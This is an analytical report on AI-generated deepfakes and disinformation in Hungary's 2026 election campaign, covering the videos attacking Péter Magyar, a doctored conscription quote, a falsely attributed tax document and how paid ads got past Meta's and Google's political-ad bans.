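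Journalists could still check the facts behind the forecast, such as whether any EU country had sent troops, who decides on Hungarian deployments and what Tisza had promised. These checks show how little supported the forecast, though they do not prove it false. But viewers remember the girl at the window from a 33-second video, and explaining the facts takes several paragraphs.

*A politikai ellenségnarratívák dramaturgiája a generatív mesterséges intelligencia korában* (Szabó Palócz, 2026), a Hungarian article on how politicians construct enemies with generative AI, offers one explanation of why corrections might not help. Szabó Palócz argues that stories about political enemies assign the roles of victim, persecutor and rescuer, and that once an audience accepts these roles, contrary facts make little difference. The execution video fits this pattern closely. The family is the victim,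 Brussels is the persecutor with Magyar as its helper, and Fidesz comes to the rescue in the last line. The article is theoretical and its Hungarian example is the pension deepfake, so it does not show that viewers of the execution video reacted this way.

Demény and colleagues cite experiments, published by Clark and Lewandowsky in 2026, in which deepfakes kept influencing people who had been warned that the videos were fake. If this also holds for political videos like these, Orbán's caption met the demand for transparency without weakening his message much. Admitting that the call was AI-generated even helped him, because the admission was the first half of the threat.

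The execution video also exposes a gap in the usual way of classifying AI content. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, an analysis written after the vote, Krekó, Demény and colleagues recommend stricter regulation of deepfakes that target opponents and mislead voters about their statements or goals. They would treat everyday campaign uses of AI, where the distinction between true and false matters less, more leniently. The telephone video is already hard to classify, since it shows Magyar without his consent but does not try to pass as a recording. The execution video shows no opponent, attributes no words to anyone and makes no claim about the past. By those tests it would count among the milder uses of AI, although the same analysis describes the campaign's AI images of war as scaremongering on an unprecedented level.

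## Videos that invented Magyar's words, acts and plans

In the autumn of 2025, Fidesz and NEM published a series of AI videos that showed Magyar announcing pension cuts, losing his temper on stage or taking a young man away to be a soldier. Fidesz later used the execution video to frighten voters without showing Magyar's face.

The table lists the six main videos roughly by how easily a viewer could have mistaken each for a real recording, starting with the easiest. The dates, publishers and view counts come from the catalogue by Demény and colleagues.

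| Date | Publisher | Scene | Genuine element | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Balázs Orbán | Magyar announces pension cuts | Remarks by other people associated with Tisza | 500,000 |
| 13 October 2025 | Fidesz parliamentary group | Magyar smashes a cardboard Orbán | The rally and the cardboard figure | 239,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | NEM | Magyar seizes a conscript | A cut clip of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi | 10 million |
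| 17 October 2025 | NEM | Magyar in a straitjacket | None recorded | 7.4 million |
| December 2025 | NEM | The "Tisza Santa Claus" | None recorded | 17 million |
| 10 October 2025 | NEM | A cartoon-style attack | None recorded | 28 million |

The less convincing videos generally drew larger audiences. The two most convincing ones together had about 740,000 views, while the cartoon had 28 million. NEM's advertising explains much of that gap. Most views of these six videos were of scenes that people could recognise as artificial.

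### The pension deepfake

Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign chief, posted the 38-second pension video on Facebook on 28 October. In it, Magyar appears to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions should be taxed, and the video had no AI label, according to the Reuters report *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* (Komuves, 2025). Party leaders normally talk about pensions six months before an election, so the scene itself gave viewers no hint that it was invented, unlike von der Leyen's call to Magyar, which included a thunderstorm and a red telephone.

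Magyar never said these things. Demény and colleagues found that other people associated with Tisza had made the statements about pension cuts, but the researchers neither name those people nor quote the original remarks. It is therefore hard to judge how far the video distorted the words as well as misattributing them.

Balázs Orbán defended the video by saying he had exposed something true, and he accused Magyar of wanting to "silence those who uncover their real intentions". On this view, the video only showed Magyar saying what people around him had already let slip. But a party can disown an adviser who calls pensions too generous, and voters can decide how much that adviser matters, whereas the same remark from the party leader is close to an election promise. If Balázs Orbán had recordings of the original remarks, he could have posted those, with the speakers' names and whatever they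 said next.

The subject also made the video more dangerous, because the people with the most to lose from a pension cut are the least sure they can spot a fake. In the survey Political Capital commissioned in March 2026, respondents aged 65 and over rated their ability to recognise AI videos below 3 on a five-point scale, while those under 30 gave themselves 4.3.

Balázs Orbán had posted another realistic fake earlier that autumn, an AI video in which a Tisza activist sends people from the party's own stall to the Fidesz one. Telex found its quality misleadingly high and thought that mostly the sound gave it away. The pension video was similarly realistic but showed the opposition leader, and Magyar announced the day after it was posted that he would file a criminal complaint.

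### The cardboard Orbán

The altered rally footage came two weeks before the pension video. Magyar had taken a life-sized cardboard cutout of Viktor Orbán on stage at several rallies that autumn. Someone took a recording of one of these rallies and added an AI-generated sequence in which he smashes the cutout near the edge of the stage.

The Fidesz parliamentary group took the clip from *Harcosok órája* ("Warriors' Hour"), a talk show hosted by the group's spokesman, Balázs Németh. Németh was interviewing Boglárka Futó, a journalist from the pro-government channel Hír TV, and told viewers before playing the video that it was AI-generated. The parliamentary group cut this announcement from its excerpt, so Németh and Futó appear to be discussing a genuine recording. The group captioned the excerpt "Péter Magyar's nerves are wearing thin."

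This edit is better evidence of an intention to deceive than the telephone or bathtub videos, because Fidesz could argue that everyone could see those weren't real. Here someone had a version with a spoken warning and published one without it. The editor may only have wanted a shorter clip, but that would not explain the caption, which treats the outburst as real. Fidesz had not substantively answered Telex's questions when Telex published its article. On 17 November, five weeks after the post, AFP's fact-checkers showed that the footage was manipulated.

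### A straitjacket and an eight-second clip

The remark about Magyar's nerves was part of a wider effort to portray him as mentally unfit. According to Demény and colleagues, Fidesz and its allies created a character who was detached from reality, compulsively dishonest and aggressive. On 10 October, World Mental Health Day, the pro-government magazine Mandiner ran an article about greetings to Magyar for the occasion. In the television clip that Gergely Gulyás posted that month, a presenter says he thinks the Tisza leader has lost his mind, and the programme cuts to AI footage of Magyar raging in front of a computer.

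NEM went furthest, publishing a video on 17 October that showed Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering incoherently in a psychiatric isolation room. Few people can have thought it was real, since Magyar was touring the country and speaking in public. It also contains no claim that a journalist could check, so it is best understood as an insult. The cardboard clip may still have made it more effective, because viewers who believed that Magyar had gone berserk on stage four days earlier had a reason to find the straitjacket fitting. But NEM and the parliamentary group published the two videos separately, and nobody has shown that they planned them together.

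A shorter clip on the same theme has no known connection to Fidesz. According to the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, the administrator of a Facebook page on Hungarian politics posted it on 4 November. In the eight-second clip, Magyar appears to complain with exaggerated frustration about robocalls, the campaign calls that are common in Hungary. The caption refers to an interview that Magyar had walked out of and presents the video as the reason he was "raging". Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) notes that the facial expressions and speaking style look inauthentic. Hundreds of users still reported the clip, and Meta left it up.

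### Santa Claus and the cartoon

The least realistic videos had the largest audiences. Before Christmas, NEM published one in which a "Tisza Santa Claus" brings a family gifts that harm every generation. Demény and colleagues do not list the gifts, but the family setting suited Fidesz's message. Fidesz had spent the autumn accusing Tisza of planning pension cuts, tax increases and conscription, and each of these would hurt someone in a large family.

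The cartoon-style video of 10 October was a new format for NEM. It has 28 million plays, the most in the catalogue, which Demény and colleagues attribute to both its style and extensive paid promotion. The advertising makes any comparison rough, but NEM clearly did not need realism to get an audience. Any false belief viewers took from the video must have come from its accusation, as with the "Two-Faced" comic.

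### The conscription video and a cut sentence

In the video of 31 October, Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi, Tisza's defence expert, break into a young couple's home and drag the man away to serve as a soldier. The break-in alone would be hard to believe, since party leaders do not round up conscripts in person. But NEM also inserted a real recording in which Ruszin-Szendi calls for the return of compulsory military service.

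Someone had cut that recording in the middle of a sentence. The two versions, in the translation EDMO gives, are these:

| Version | Ruszin-Szendi's words |
|---|---|
| As cut | "we should reintroduce mandatory military service" |
| In full | "today, the situation in Hungary is not such that, in optimal circumstances," followed by the words in the row above |

The clip leaves out the half of Ruszin-Szendi's sentence that contains the word "not", so he appears to demand conscription. In the full sentence, he says Hungary does not need it at present.

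Tisza's defence expert did not rule out conscription for good. The prime minister's website, miniszterelnok.hu, describes another video with the same quotation and includes more of what he said next, "We haven't done away with it, we have only suspended it". He then urged caution. Fidesz could honestly have told voters that he regarded conscription as suspended rather than abolished, and could reasonably have asked Magyar whether he agreed, but this would have given voters a much weaker reason to sign a petition.

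The clip was first used for the petition, which Fidelitas, the youth wing of Fidesz, launched on 13 October. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) recounts that the cut recording was embedded on the campaign's website. Lakmusz exposed the edit on 15 October, so anyone could have looked up the complete sentence for more than two weeks before NEM used the clip.

Others also used the quotation after the correction. In November, Magyar Nemzet's *Hungarian Youth Will Be Enlisted if Peter Magyar Comes to Power* (2025) reported a speech by István Mohácsy, the president of Fidelitas. Mohácsy said that Ruszin-Szendi, "the failed soldier", had openly demanded the return of conscription. The government then printed the misleading quote in a pamphlet for pensioners, many of whom have grandchildren.

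Viktor Orbán had already combined AI scenes with a cut clip of the same politician earlier in 2025. During a government mail-in vote on Ukraine's EU membership, he posted a video of Hungarian soldiers leaving for Ukraine and coming home in coffins. It opens with Ruszin-Szendi saying that if Ukraine were in the EU or NATO, it would be right for Hungarian forces to go there. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán targets Ukraine’s EU bid with shocking AI video* found that the remark came from a six-month-old interview and had been taken out of context, with the end of the sentence cut off. miniszterelnok.hu's *We don’t want our children to be sent to the Ukrainian front* repeats the shortened quotation. According to AFP, the video also ran as a Facebook advertisement and on state television.

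The combination is effective because it gives viewers a frightening scene and what looks like proof in the speaker's own words. Many people would scroll past the cut clip alone because it only shows a man talking, and a viewer can dismiss the AI scene alone as invented. Someone who recognizes that the break-in is AI-generated may still believe the quotation. Krekó and colleagues write that Fidesz used AI to make its messages appear more credible. The conscription video is a good example, although the real footage supplied most of its credibility.

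A later video targeted another Tisza politician, István Kapitány. Pro-government media first distorted one of his quotes so that Tisza seemed to be hiding its programme on purpose. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz politician, then made an AI video of Kapitány speaking the distorted sentence, so the misquotation looked like a genuine recording. NEM's video had instead used a genuine recording to support an invented scene. EDMO reports that Hidvéghi's video did carry an AI label, though an inconspicuous one.

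### Where the tax claims came from

The claims about Tisza's taxes came mainly from documents that Index, a large news site aligned with the government, published as the party's own. On 26 August 2025, Index wrote about a memo dated 17 July, which Tisza's economic cabinet had supposedly prepared for the party leadership. Index wrote in its headline that the party might be preparing a "brutal" income tax increase. According to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*, Tisza had no economic cabinet. A few weeks after the Index article, the public broadcaster showed NEM's invented reporter interviewing an invented citizen about Tisza's taxes.

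On 25 November, Index reported that it had obtained a larger document, an economic plan several hundred pages long that Hungarians came to know as the 600-page Tisza programme. Under the plan, Tisza would supposedly raise an extra 1,300 billion forints a year (roughly €3.5 billion) through higher taxes and contributions, introduce new charges on wealth, capital income, businesses and consumer goods, and privatise social insurance.

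Index reported in its headline that Magyar's party "may be preparing" this. The headline of Magyar Nemzet's *Brutális, 1300 milliárdos megszorításra készül a Tisza Párt* (2025), published the same morning, omitted the "may" and stated that the complete plan had become public. Two days later, Fidesz politicians were warning of a tax on cats and dogs, to which Magyar replied that he would tax only domestic zebras.

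On 1 December Index put the whole document online in three files. Its title translates as "Hungary 2027–2035: Economic Convergence Programme, Collection of Policy Studies" and does not mention Tisza.

Balázs Orbán posted the pension deepfake four weeks before Index wrote about the 600 pages, so the deepfake cannot have been based on them. The pension attack relied on remarks by people around Tisza, while the tax attack relied on documents that turned out not to be Tisza's. Voters who saw the Santa video or the one of von der Leyen directing Magyar's car had no reason to distinguish between the two attacks.

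The government also repeated the tax claims in its state-funded national consultation, although they came from a document that was not Tisza's. Magyar said the government had put the document's false claims in the questionnaire and spent billions of forints distributing them. The consultation's campaign was already running by 28 November, only three days after the Index article about the 600-page document, so the August memo, or the general accusation that grew out of it, is a more likely source for the questions.

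### AI and the 600 pages

AI's role in the document is less certain than its role in the videos. Daily News Hungary reports that, according to Magyar, the court that heard Tisza's case established that AI had "hallucinated" some of the references, meaning the sources did not exist. Index did not mention AI when it later corrected its articles.

The claim is plausible, since chatbots are known to invent references and anyone forging such a long document would have good reason to use one. But invented references would show only that someone used AI for part of the text, not that AI wrote all of it or that its author meant to pass it off as Tisza's. The title would fit an unrelated collection of studies just as well as a forgery.

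### The rulings against Index

The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled on the 600-page document on 14 January 2026. Index's editor-in-chief, Zoltán Fekete-Szalóky, had testified in the case. Magyar declared that "the Fidesz campaign has definitively collapsed." Index acknowledged that the court had ordered a correction, but pointed out that Tisza had disputed virtually every claim in the article and that the court had upheld only part of the complaint. The correction was much shorter than the one Tisza had asked for. Index announced that it would appeal the first-instance ruling.

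In the same week, the same court ordered Index to correct its article on the August memo. The court had ruled in September 2025 that no correction was necessary because the article expressed an opinion, but an appeal court overturned this in December and sent the case back for a new hearing. For most of the autumn, Index could therefore truthfully say that a court had sided with it, and Fidesz and NEM published most of their attacks on Tisza's supposed domestic plans during that time.

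Demény and colleagues write that a court later ruled the alleged plans on pensions, taxes and conscription false. The court's decisions in the Index cases were narrower and concerned two tax documents and whether they came from Tisza. The evidence against the conscription claim comes from Lakmusz and the full sentence, not from these judgments.

Index published the first correction to its articles only after Fidesz had lost the election. *444 nappal később igazított helyre az Index* (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026), an article on the news site 444, links to a report from March that already called the finding against one of the tax plans final. Index published three more corrections on the evening of 13 November 2026, 444 days after the article on the August memo.

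These corrections settle the main question without relying on Magyar's word. In *Helyreigazítás* (2026) ("Correction"), Index admits that the August memo was false and that nothing about Tisza's income tax policy could be inferred from it. In another notice with the same title, Index goes through the 25 November article claim by claim, each time retracting the statement that the document was Tisza's economic plan. It makes the same admission about the files it put online on 1 December.

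Index called only the memo false. It conceded that the 600-page document was not Tisza's plan, but did not explain who had written it or how the paper had obtained it. The corrections clear Tisza but do not identify a forger or show whether anyone in Fidesz knew where the document came from.

Fidesz still campaigns on Tisza's taxes, but it now cites real ones. In October 2026 András Kármán, who had testified for Tisza in the Index case, announced stricter tax rules that would also affect large companies, as Balogh (2026) reported in *Adózási szigorításokat jelentett be Kármán András, a nagyvállalatok sem ússzák meg*. Duties on tobacco, spirits and very sugary drinks might also rise. On 1 December, in a statement Gondola published as *Fidesz* (2026), the Fidesz parliamentary group counted 26 tax increases under the new government, including a wealth tax due to start in 2027, and accused Magyar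 of having promised tax cuts. The 600-page document had also included charges on wealth and consumer goods. Voters can reasonably hold the new taxes against Magyar, but the overlap is not evidence that Tisza wrote the document.

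## How the videos reached voters despite the advertising ban

NEM's AI videos of Magyar reached most of their audience through Facebook ads of a kind that Meta had officially stopped selling. TikTok had banned political advertising in 2019, Google ended it in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October. NEM published its most-viewed video, the cartoon with 28 million plays, on 10 October, four days after Meta's ban began, and promoted it with six ads.

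On the same day, an EU regulation on political advertising took effect. It set detailed transparency and targeting rules for companies that carry political ads but did not ban the ads themselves. Google and Meta chose to leave the market rather than comply. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) quotes Meta's argument that staying would have meant offering "an advertising product which doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it.

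The ban was company policy, and it depended on the companies' ability to recognise a political ad. The regulation defines political ads broadly, as any message by or for a political actor that is not purely private or commercial, and any message designed to influence an election. An ad showing the opposition leader in a straitjacket six months before a vote is political under that definition, whoever pays for it.

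### Who paid before the ban

Fidesz and its allies had the most to lose from the advertising ban. Between 29 December 2024 and 27 September 2025, advertisers in Hungary spent €10.59 million on political ads on Meta's and Google's platforms. The government side paid 87% of that, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*.

| Who paid | Amount | Share |
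|---|---|---|
| Fidesz and its politicians | €3.39 million | 32% |
| Allied groups, including NEM | €3.10 million | 29% |
| Pro-government media | €1.89 million | 18% |
| Government institutions | €0.82 million | 8% |
| All other parties and politicians | €0.84 million | 8% |

Other media, civil society groups and advertisers outside these categories paid the remaining 5%.

The allied groups spent almost as much as Fidesz itself. They were the biggest advertisers on Google's platforms, mainly because the government side had outsourced its video campaigns to them, including smear videos. Such groups were already running these campaigns when NEM advertised the attacks on Magyar that autumn.

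In Europe, only advertisers in Germany, Italy and Sweden spent more on Meta's platforms in those nine months than advertisers in Hungary, and only those in Denmark spent more per inhabitant. Lakmusz's *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025) concluded that the end of political advertising could affect Hungary more than any other EU country. Pro-government advertisers sharply increased their spending in the month before the deadline.

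No comparable total exists for the period after the ban. Meta publishes spending only for ads it has classified as political, and only as a range. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) calculates from those ranges that NEM spent at least 24.7 million forints (€64,300) on 47 ads between 10 October and 4 December. That is less than NEM's advertising company had spent on Facebook and Instagram in July alone. But the true figure could be several times the minimum, because 21 of the 47 ads were in the top range, which starts at a million forints and has no upper limit, and NEM ran 29 more ads for which Meta disclosed no spending.

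The ban removed most political advertising from both platforms. Many of the biggest spenders disappeared, and others ran far fewer political ads. According to UTS, Lakmusz's journalists think the ban did more good than harm because it disrupted a propaganda operation that had spent €5.4 million on political ads during the 2024 European elections. But Liberties (2026), a civil liberties network that monitored the campaign until 20 February, found that transparency had declined since the ban and that researchers had more trouble tracing ads or viewing the ones Meta had removed.

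### From upload to relaunch

An AI video typically reached voters like this:

1. NEM posted the video on its Facebook page.
2. It bought ads for the video, usually in several versions.
3. Meta's filter checked the ads at launch, did not recognise them as political and let them run.
4. The ads ran for hours or days, and the views accumulated.
5. Meta reviewed the running ads, reclassified some of them as political and took those down.
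6. The advertiser could then submit the same ad again.

Advertising mattered most. Seven of the eight AI videos that NEM advertised between October and early December got between 1.6 million and 28 million views, while one it published without advertising got 28,000. The eighth advertised video got only 121,000, so advertising did not guarantee a large audience, and a single unadvertised video is a small basis for comparison. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by the quality of the videos.

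Advertisers often evaded the ban by leaving out whatever the filter might recognise. In one NEM cartoon, almost certainly the one with 28 million plays, a fox warns animals on the banks of the Tisza about a new property tax. Any Hungarian adult would understand the reference, but the video names no party and shows no politician. The government's billboards for its national consultation showed von der Leyen, but the nearly identical Facebook ad left out her face. Google also let the government's ads through. It filed two with the same text, about "the West's puppets" wanting to raise taxes, under "Beauty and Personal Care" and "Arts and Entertainment".

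But NEM did not disguise all of its videos. The straitjacket video showed Magyar's face throughout, and Meta still sold ads for it. Hunyadi and colleagues suggest that the cause was flawed algorithms, little investment in a small market with an unusual language, or unwillingness to act, but they could not tell which from outside the company.

Meta's later reviews were inconsistent. By 4 December it had removed 47 of NEM's 76 ads. Ten of those had been up for less than an hour, but eighteen had run for at least a week. NEM had advertised one video, probably the conscription one, in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience. Meta classified 21 of them as political but not the other nine. It classified the seven ads for the Santa Claus video as political only after NEM's campaign for it had ended. The decision put the ads' spending on record but came too late to affect their audience.

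In February, Meta eventually classified all 15 ads for the red telephone video as political. Several had already reached more than 400,000 users each.

Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes advertisers who relaunched ads as soon as Meta removed them. The copies sometimes ran for several hours before Meta took them down again, and the advertisers could repeat this many times. It should be much easier for Meta to recognise a copy of an ad its reviewers have already rejected than to judge a new one.

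In the last week of the campaign, Orbán's supporters accused Meta of interfering in the election against him, but Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections*, found no evidence of this.

### Ads by Fidesz candidates

Fidesz's own candidates also got ads past the filter, mostly by simpler means than a fairy tale. Between 1 and 25 January 2026, 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 ads on Facebook. Meta classified 19 as political and removed them, while the other 162 ran without interference, according to a Political Capital count reported in Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026).

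Zita Kelei, a candidate in Somogy county, placed the most ads, 39. Meta removed her ad about a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory, but six days later she was advertising another post about survey results. Balázs Németh, who had shown the cardboard Orbán video on his talk show, placed 37. Meta removed one in which he talked about Tisza's István Kapitány. Lakmusz found no noticeable difference between the ads that Meta removed and the ones it let through.

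Some of these ads had little political content. Zsolt Papp, a candidate and president of the agricultural chamber, advertised a post about a salt cave. Political Capital argues that anything on a registered candidate's page is political, which fits the EU definition because it starts with who is speaking. Meta seems to have judged ads mainly by their content, an approach Liberties also criticised. Judged that way, Papp's post looks harmless unless the reviewer knows he is running for parliament.

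The figures do not clearly support Political Capital's belief that AI-generated material gets past the filters more easily than other content. Meta eventually removed 62% of NEM's ads for AI videos but only about 10% of the candidates' ads. The comparison is rough, because Meta had more time to review NEM's ads and the candidates' posts were much milder. Still, candidates could clearly get ads past the filters without AI.

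The Tisza candidates running against the four most active Fidesz advertisers had placed no ads, but Tisza did advertise elsewhere. Lakmusz's digest *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures* reports that in the first six weeks of 2026, Political Capital found 457 political ads from Fidesz, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition, a smaller opposition party. It does not break the figure down by party.

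The ads may also have broken EU law, because they lacked the information it requires. But Hungary had not yet given any authority the power to enforce it. Even if it had, the Hungarian regulator would have been responsible only for the advertiser, and the Irish regulator for Meta.

### How many people saw the car video

NEM's video of von der Leyen directing Magyar's driving is useful for estimating an audience because all six of its ads ran for the full week without Meta interrupting them. The video had 9.2 million views, and each ad reached between 414,000 and 897,000 users, in a country with 8.1 million registered voters.

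Views count plays, so 9.2 million views do not mean that every voter saw the video. Reach estimates how many different accounts saw an ad, which is closer to a count of people. But Meta calculates reach separately for each ad, so if the six figures were added together, someone who saw three of the ads would be counted three times.

The number of different accounts that the six ads reached together must lie between the largest single reach and the sum of all six:

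largest reach ≤ different accounts ≤ sum of the six reaches

Together, the six ads reached between 897,000 and about 4.9 million accounts, equal to 11% to 60% of registered voters. The lower figure would be correct if everyone who saw one of the smaller ads also saw the largest. The upper figure is the most the ads could have reached if nobody saw more than one. Demény and colleagues give only the smallest and largest audiences, 414,000 and 897,000 accounts, so the upper figure counts the other four ads at 897,000 each.

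The total depends on how much the audiences overlapped. If NEM aimed each version at a different group, as it did with the video it advertised in 30 versions, the total was probably closer to the sum of the six audiences. If it showed all six to mostly the same people, the total was not far above 897,000.

The Santa Claus video had 17 million views, and Meta's ad library shows that its ads reached at least 1.9 million different users, which is no more than nine views per user. At nine views each, the car video's 9.2 million views would come from about a million accounts. This rough estimate is probably low because the 1.9 million is a minimum.

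The reach figures also count accounts rather than voters, and some accounts belong to teenagers or to people who have more than one. But the figures leave out anyone who saw the video only because a friend shared it. They also don't measure how many people watched to the end. The safest estimate is that the ads showed the video to at least 900,000 accounts and possibly several million, a very large audience in Hungary that may still have been a minority of voters.

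### "Not Our War" and the justice minister's constituency

Advertising was most concentrated in Pest County 5, a constituency of five municipalities near Budapest with about 76,000 eligible voters. Justice minister Bence Tuzson was standing for re-election there. He had won in 2022 with 46% of the vote, so a single strong challenger could threaten him.

The Facebook page "Not Our War", created on 20 December 2025, described itself as a news and media service. It posted its first video on 3 January and by 20 February had 15 AI videos, most of them showing a Hungarian soldier who is killed or wounded and leaves a loved one behind. The page had only 338 followers, but its videos had been played 793,500 times because whoever ran it had bought 132 ads.

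Lakmusz found that 93 of those ads went only to the five municipities in Tuzson's constituency and 39 to the whole country. Demény and colleagues write that the ads targeted only the constituency, which is an overstatement for this period. They later counted 380 ads for "Not Our War" and another 93 for "Not Our Path", a similar page whose operator is also unknown. Four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, more than two for every eligible voter in the constituency, though some must have come from elsewhere.

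Ads showed the wedding video with the widest reach to 77,000 users, slightly more than the number of voters in the constituency. That figure may include minors and people reached by the national ads, so not every voter there necessarily saw the video. But a campaign that would have been small nationally could reach much of a single constituency.

By 20 February, Meta had removed 18 of the 132 ads for being too violent rather than for being political. It later classified some of the ads as political. Their political purpose was easy to miss because the videos did not feature Magyar, name a party or identify the war the soldiers were fighting in. They worked as an attack on him only because Fidesz was telling the same voters elsewhere that he would send their sons to Ukraine.

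Several things connect "Not Our War" to Fidesz, though none proves who ran the page. Its name was already the slogan of Fidelitas's campaign against conscription. Only two of its followers were publicly visible: István Mohácsy, the president of Fidelitas, and Marianna Márky, a Fidesz county councillor who helped with Tuzson's campaign. Márky shared the page's first video and wrote three comments under it. Political Capital found other deceptive advertising in the same constituency, all of which benefited Tuzson.

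Márky's comments are the strongest evidence among these details, because a page with so few followers is hard to come across by chance. But she could have seen one of its ads, like anyone else in the area. The page also began posting war scenes six weeks before Fidesz published its similar execution video, so it cannot simply have been copying the party. The page was most likely part of a campaign by people close to Fidesz, but neither Tuzson nor the party had any official tie to it, and nobody has shown who paid for the ads.

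### Networks with no known operator

Other AI videos spread without advertising, through anonymous accounts. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, identified 34 such accounts on TikTok, 22 of them created within two days in January 2026. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) reports that the accounts had posted hundreds of AI videos attacking Magyar, with about 10 million views in total.

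The videos ranged from talking animals to fake news bulletins. One account, whose name means "Brussels Operation", posted six bulletins in which an AI-generated newsreader discussed Magyar's supposed anger problem. The bulletins included real clips of him looking mildly irritated by technical faults. In one bulletin, a "behavioural scientist" said that such conduct often leads to violence, but NewsGuard found no evidence that the scientist exists. Together, the bulletins had 385,000 views. Another account, which did label its videos as AI, showed an AI-generated Johnny Depp warning Hungarians about their electricity bills.

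TikTok banned the accounts and confirmed that they belonged to a covert influence operation it had disrupted before. NewsGuard could not trace them to anyone. The accounts repeated Fidesz's accusations about Zelensky, conscription and Magyar's temper, but anyone who wanted Orbán to win could have copied them.

In the final week of the campaign, Lakmusz found a larger network of at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages, which had published at least 3,000 AI videos carrying the government's messages. The videos were similar in length and appeared at similar intervals, and some had similarly worded AI notices. TikTok kept deleting the accounts and new ones kept appearing, while the Facebook pages carried on almost without interruption, according to Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*. The network may have included some of the 34 accounts that NewsGuard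 found, so adding the two counts could count some accounts twice.

This network has a slightly stronger connection to the government side. About half of the pages Lakmusz found in its initial search followed both a TikTok channel linked to a pro-government celebrity and a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon. Dozens of unrelated accounts following the same two people would be an odd coincidence. But accounts can follow people without their knowledge, and Lakmusz says it is hard to tell who was behind the pages.

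Lakmusz also found a new Facebook profile in the name of "Károly", which shared misleading AI videos about Tisza's energy policy and promoted pro-government influencers. Its owner spent more than 2 million forints (over €5,000) on more than 30 ads, which according to Lakmusz reached over 7 million users. Hungary has only 9.5 million people, so that total almost certainly adds together the reach of each ad and counts some users more than once. The ads still cost only roughly a tenth of a cent for each account an ad reached. The profile picture showed a young Russian businessman, but this is not evidence of Russian involvement because anyone can copy a photograph.

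Other fake accounts were meant to make Fidesz politicians look popular. According to Political Capital, journalists at Telex uncovered about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles, some with AI-generated faces, that liked the politicians' posts in a coordinated way. Fidesz also recruited real people. It ran more than 4,000 ads on Meta's platforms inviting users to join the Fight Club and the Digital Civic Circles, according to *‘Fabricating proof’* (Desmarais, 2026). Hunyadi and colleagues had found that neither Meta nor Google classified such ads as political, and that Google filed some of them under "Autos and Vehicles". The groups increased the reach of Fidesz's posts modestly, and by much less than paid advertising had.

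### Operations attributed to Russia

Researchers attributed two other operations to Russia and distinguished them from the Hungarian networks. One, an influence campaign called Matryoshka, produced fake video news reports with the logos of real organisations and spread them on X and Telegram. A report with Microsoft's logo claimed that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian airports and banks. The reports mostly vilified Ukraine and helped Orbán only indirectly.

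Storm-1516, a Russian group, attacked Magyar with invented articles, which it published on sites that imitated news outlets and advertised on Facebook. In the last week before the vote, one article claimed that Magyar and Manfred Weber were planning a coup if Tisza lost. Another, on a copy of Tisza's website, said the party would bring back conscription. The Facebook page that advertised both had also promoted a picture of Magyar in dirty trousers. The Gnida Project, which monitors Russian disinformation, found that the picture was AI-generated and linked it to Storm-1516.

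The conscription article repeated a claim that Fidelitas and NEM had been spreading since October. A shared message is therefore weak evidence of a shared author, and this also applies to the anonymous TikTok accounts that sounded like Fidesz. The Gnida Project instead used methods to link an earlier smear campaign against Gábor Iványi, a pastor critical of Orbán, to Storm-1516. The campaign combined a newly invented investigative site, an unsourced scandal and paid promotion, as Storm-1516's campaigns usually do.

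The Russian material also had a much smaller audience. The fake articles of the final week reached tens of thousands of people, and the ads about Iványi almost 100,000, while a single ad for NEM's car video reached up to 897,000 accounts. Szilárd Teczár, a journalist at Lakmusz, told Desmarais he estimated that at least 90% of the disinformation in the campaign was domestic, and that the share could be higher if reach were considered. He pointed out that much of the Russian content was in English and on X, which matters far less in Hungarian politics than Facebook.

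### The August 2026 complaint

On 11 August 2026, Magyar's government filed a criminal complaint over public money spent on producing content for Viktor Orbán's own social media pages. The complaint did not concern advertising, including the ads against Magyar, although readers could take headlines such as The New Indian Express' *Hungary files criminal complaint over Orban's social media spending* (2026) to mean that it did.

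The money went to Triton Communications, a five-employee company owned by Fanny Kaminski, Orbán's press adviser. Under a 2022 contract, Triton supplied photographs, videos and reports on social media coverage, and received 4.23 billion forints (about €11.5 million) over 44 months. The videos averaged 15 seconds. The government said the monthly fee rose from 63.7 to 86.5 million forints while the work stayed the same, according to Telex's *Hungarian government files complaint against company of Orbán's former press advisor* (2026). Orbán's government had awarded the contract without a tender on the grounds that the prime minister was a protected person.

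Magyar's government claims that the price was at least three times too high. Népszava's *Feljelentést tett a Miniszterelnökség Orbán Viktor közösségi médiás szerződései miatt* (2026) reports that the government also says several items from 2026 looked more like campaign material than coverage of a prime minister's work. This second claim is the closest the complaint comes to the AI attacks. Orbán's page carried the telephone video in February 2026, but the government has not publicly said that Triton made it, and the press reports on the complaint do not mention AI.

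Kaminski rejected the accusation. She said Triton had also built and run the prime minister's website, provided graphic design and been on call around the clock, and that its fees had risen with inflation. Fidesz's communications director, Bertalan Havasi, called the complaint a political attack.

The complaint names no suspect. On 17 August the police confirmed that they were investigating *hűtlen kezelés*, the mismanagement of entrusted assets, according to *Hűtlen kezelés miatt nyomoz a rendőrség Orbán Viktor közösségi médiás szerződései ügyében* (Árpási, 2026). The police gave no further details. The investigation is unlikely to show who paid for NEM's ads unless they widen it beyond Triton's contract.

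## Labels, law and the complaint over the pension deepfake

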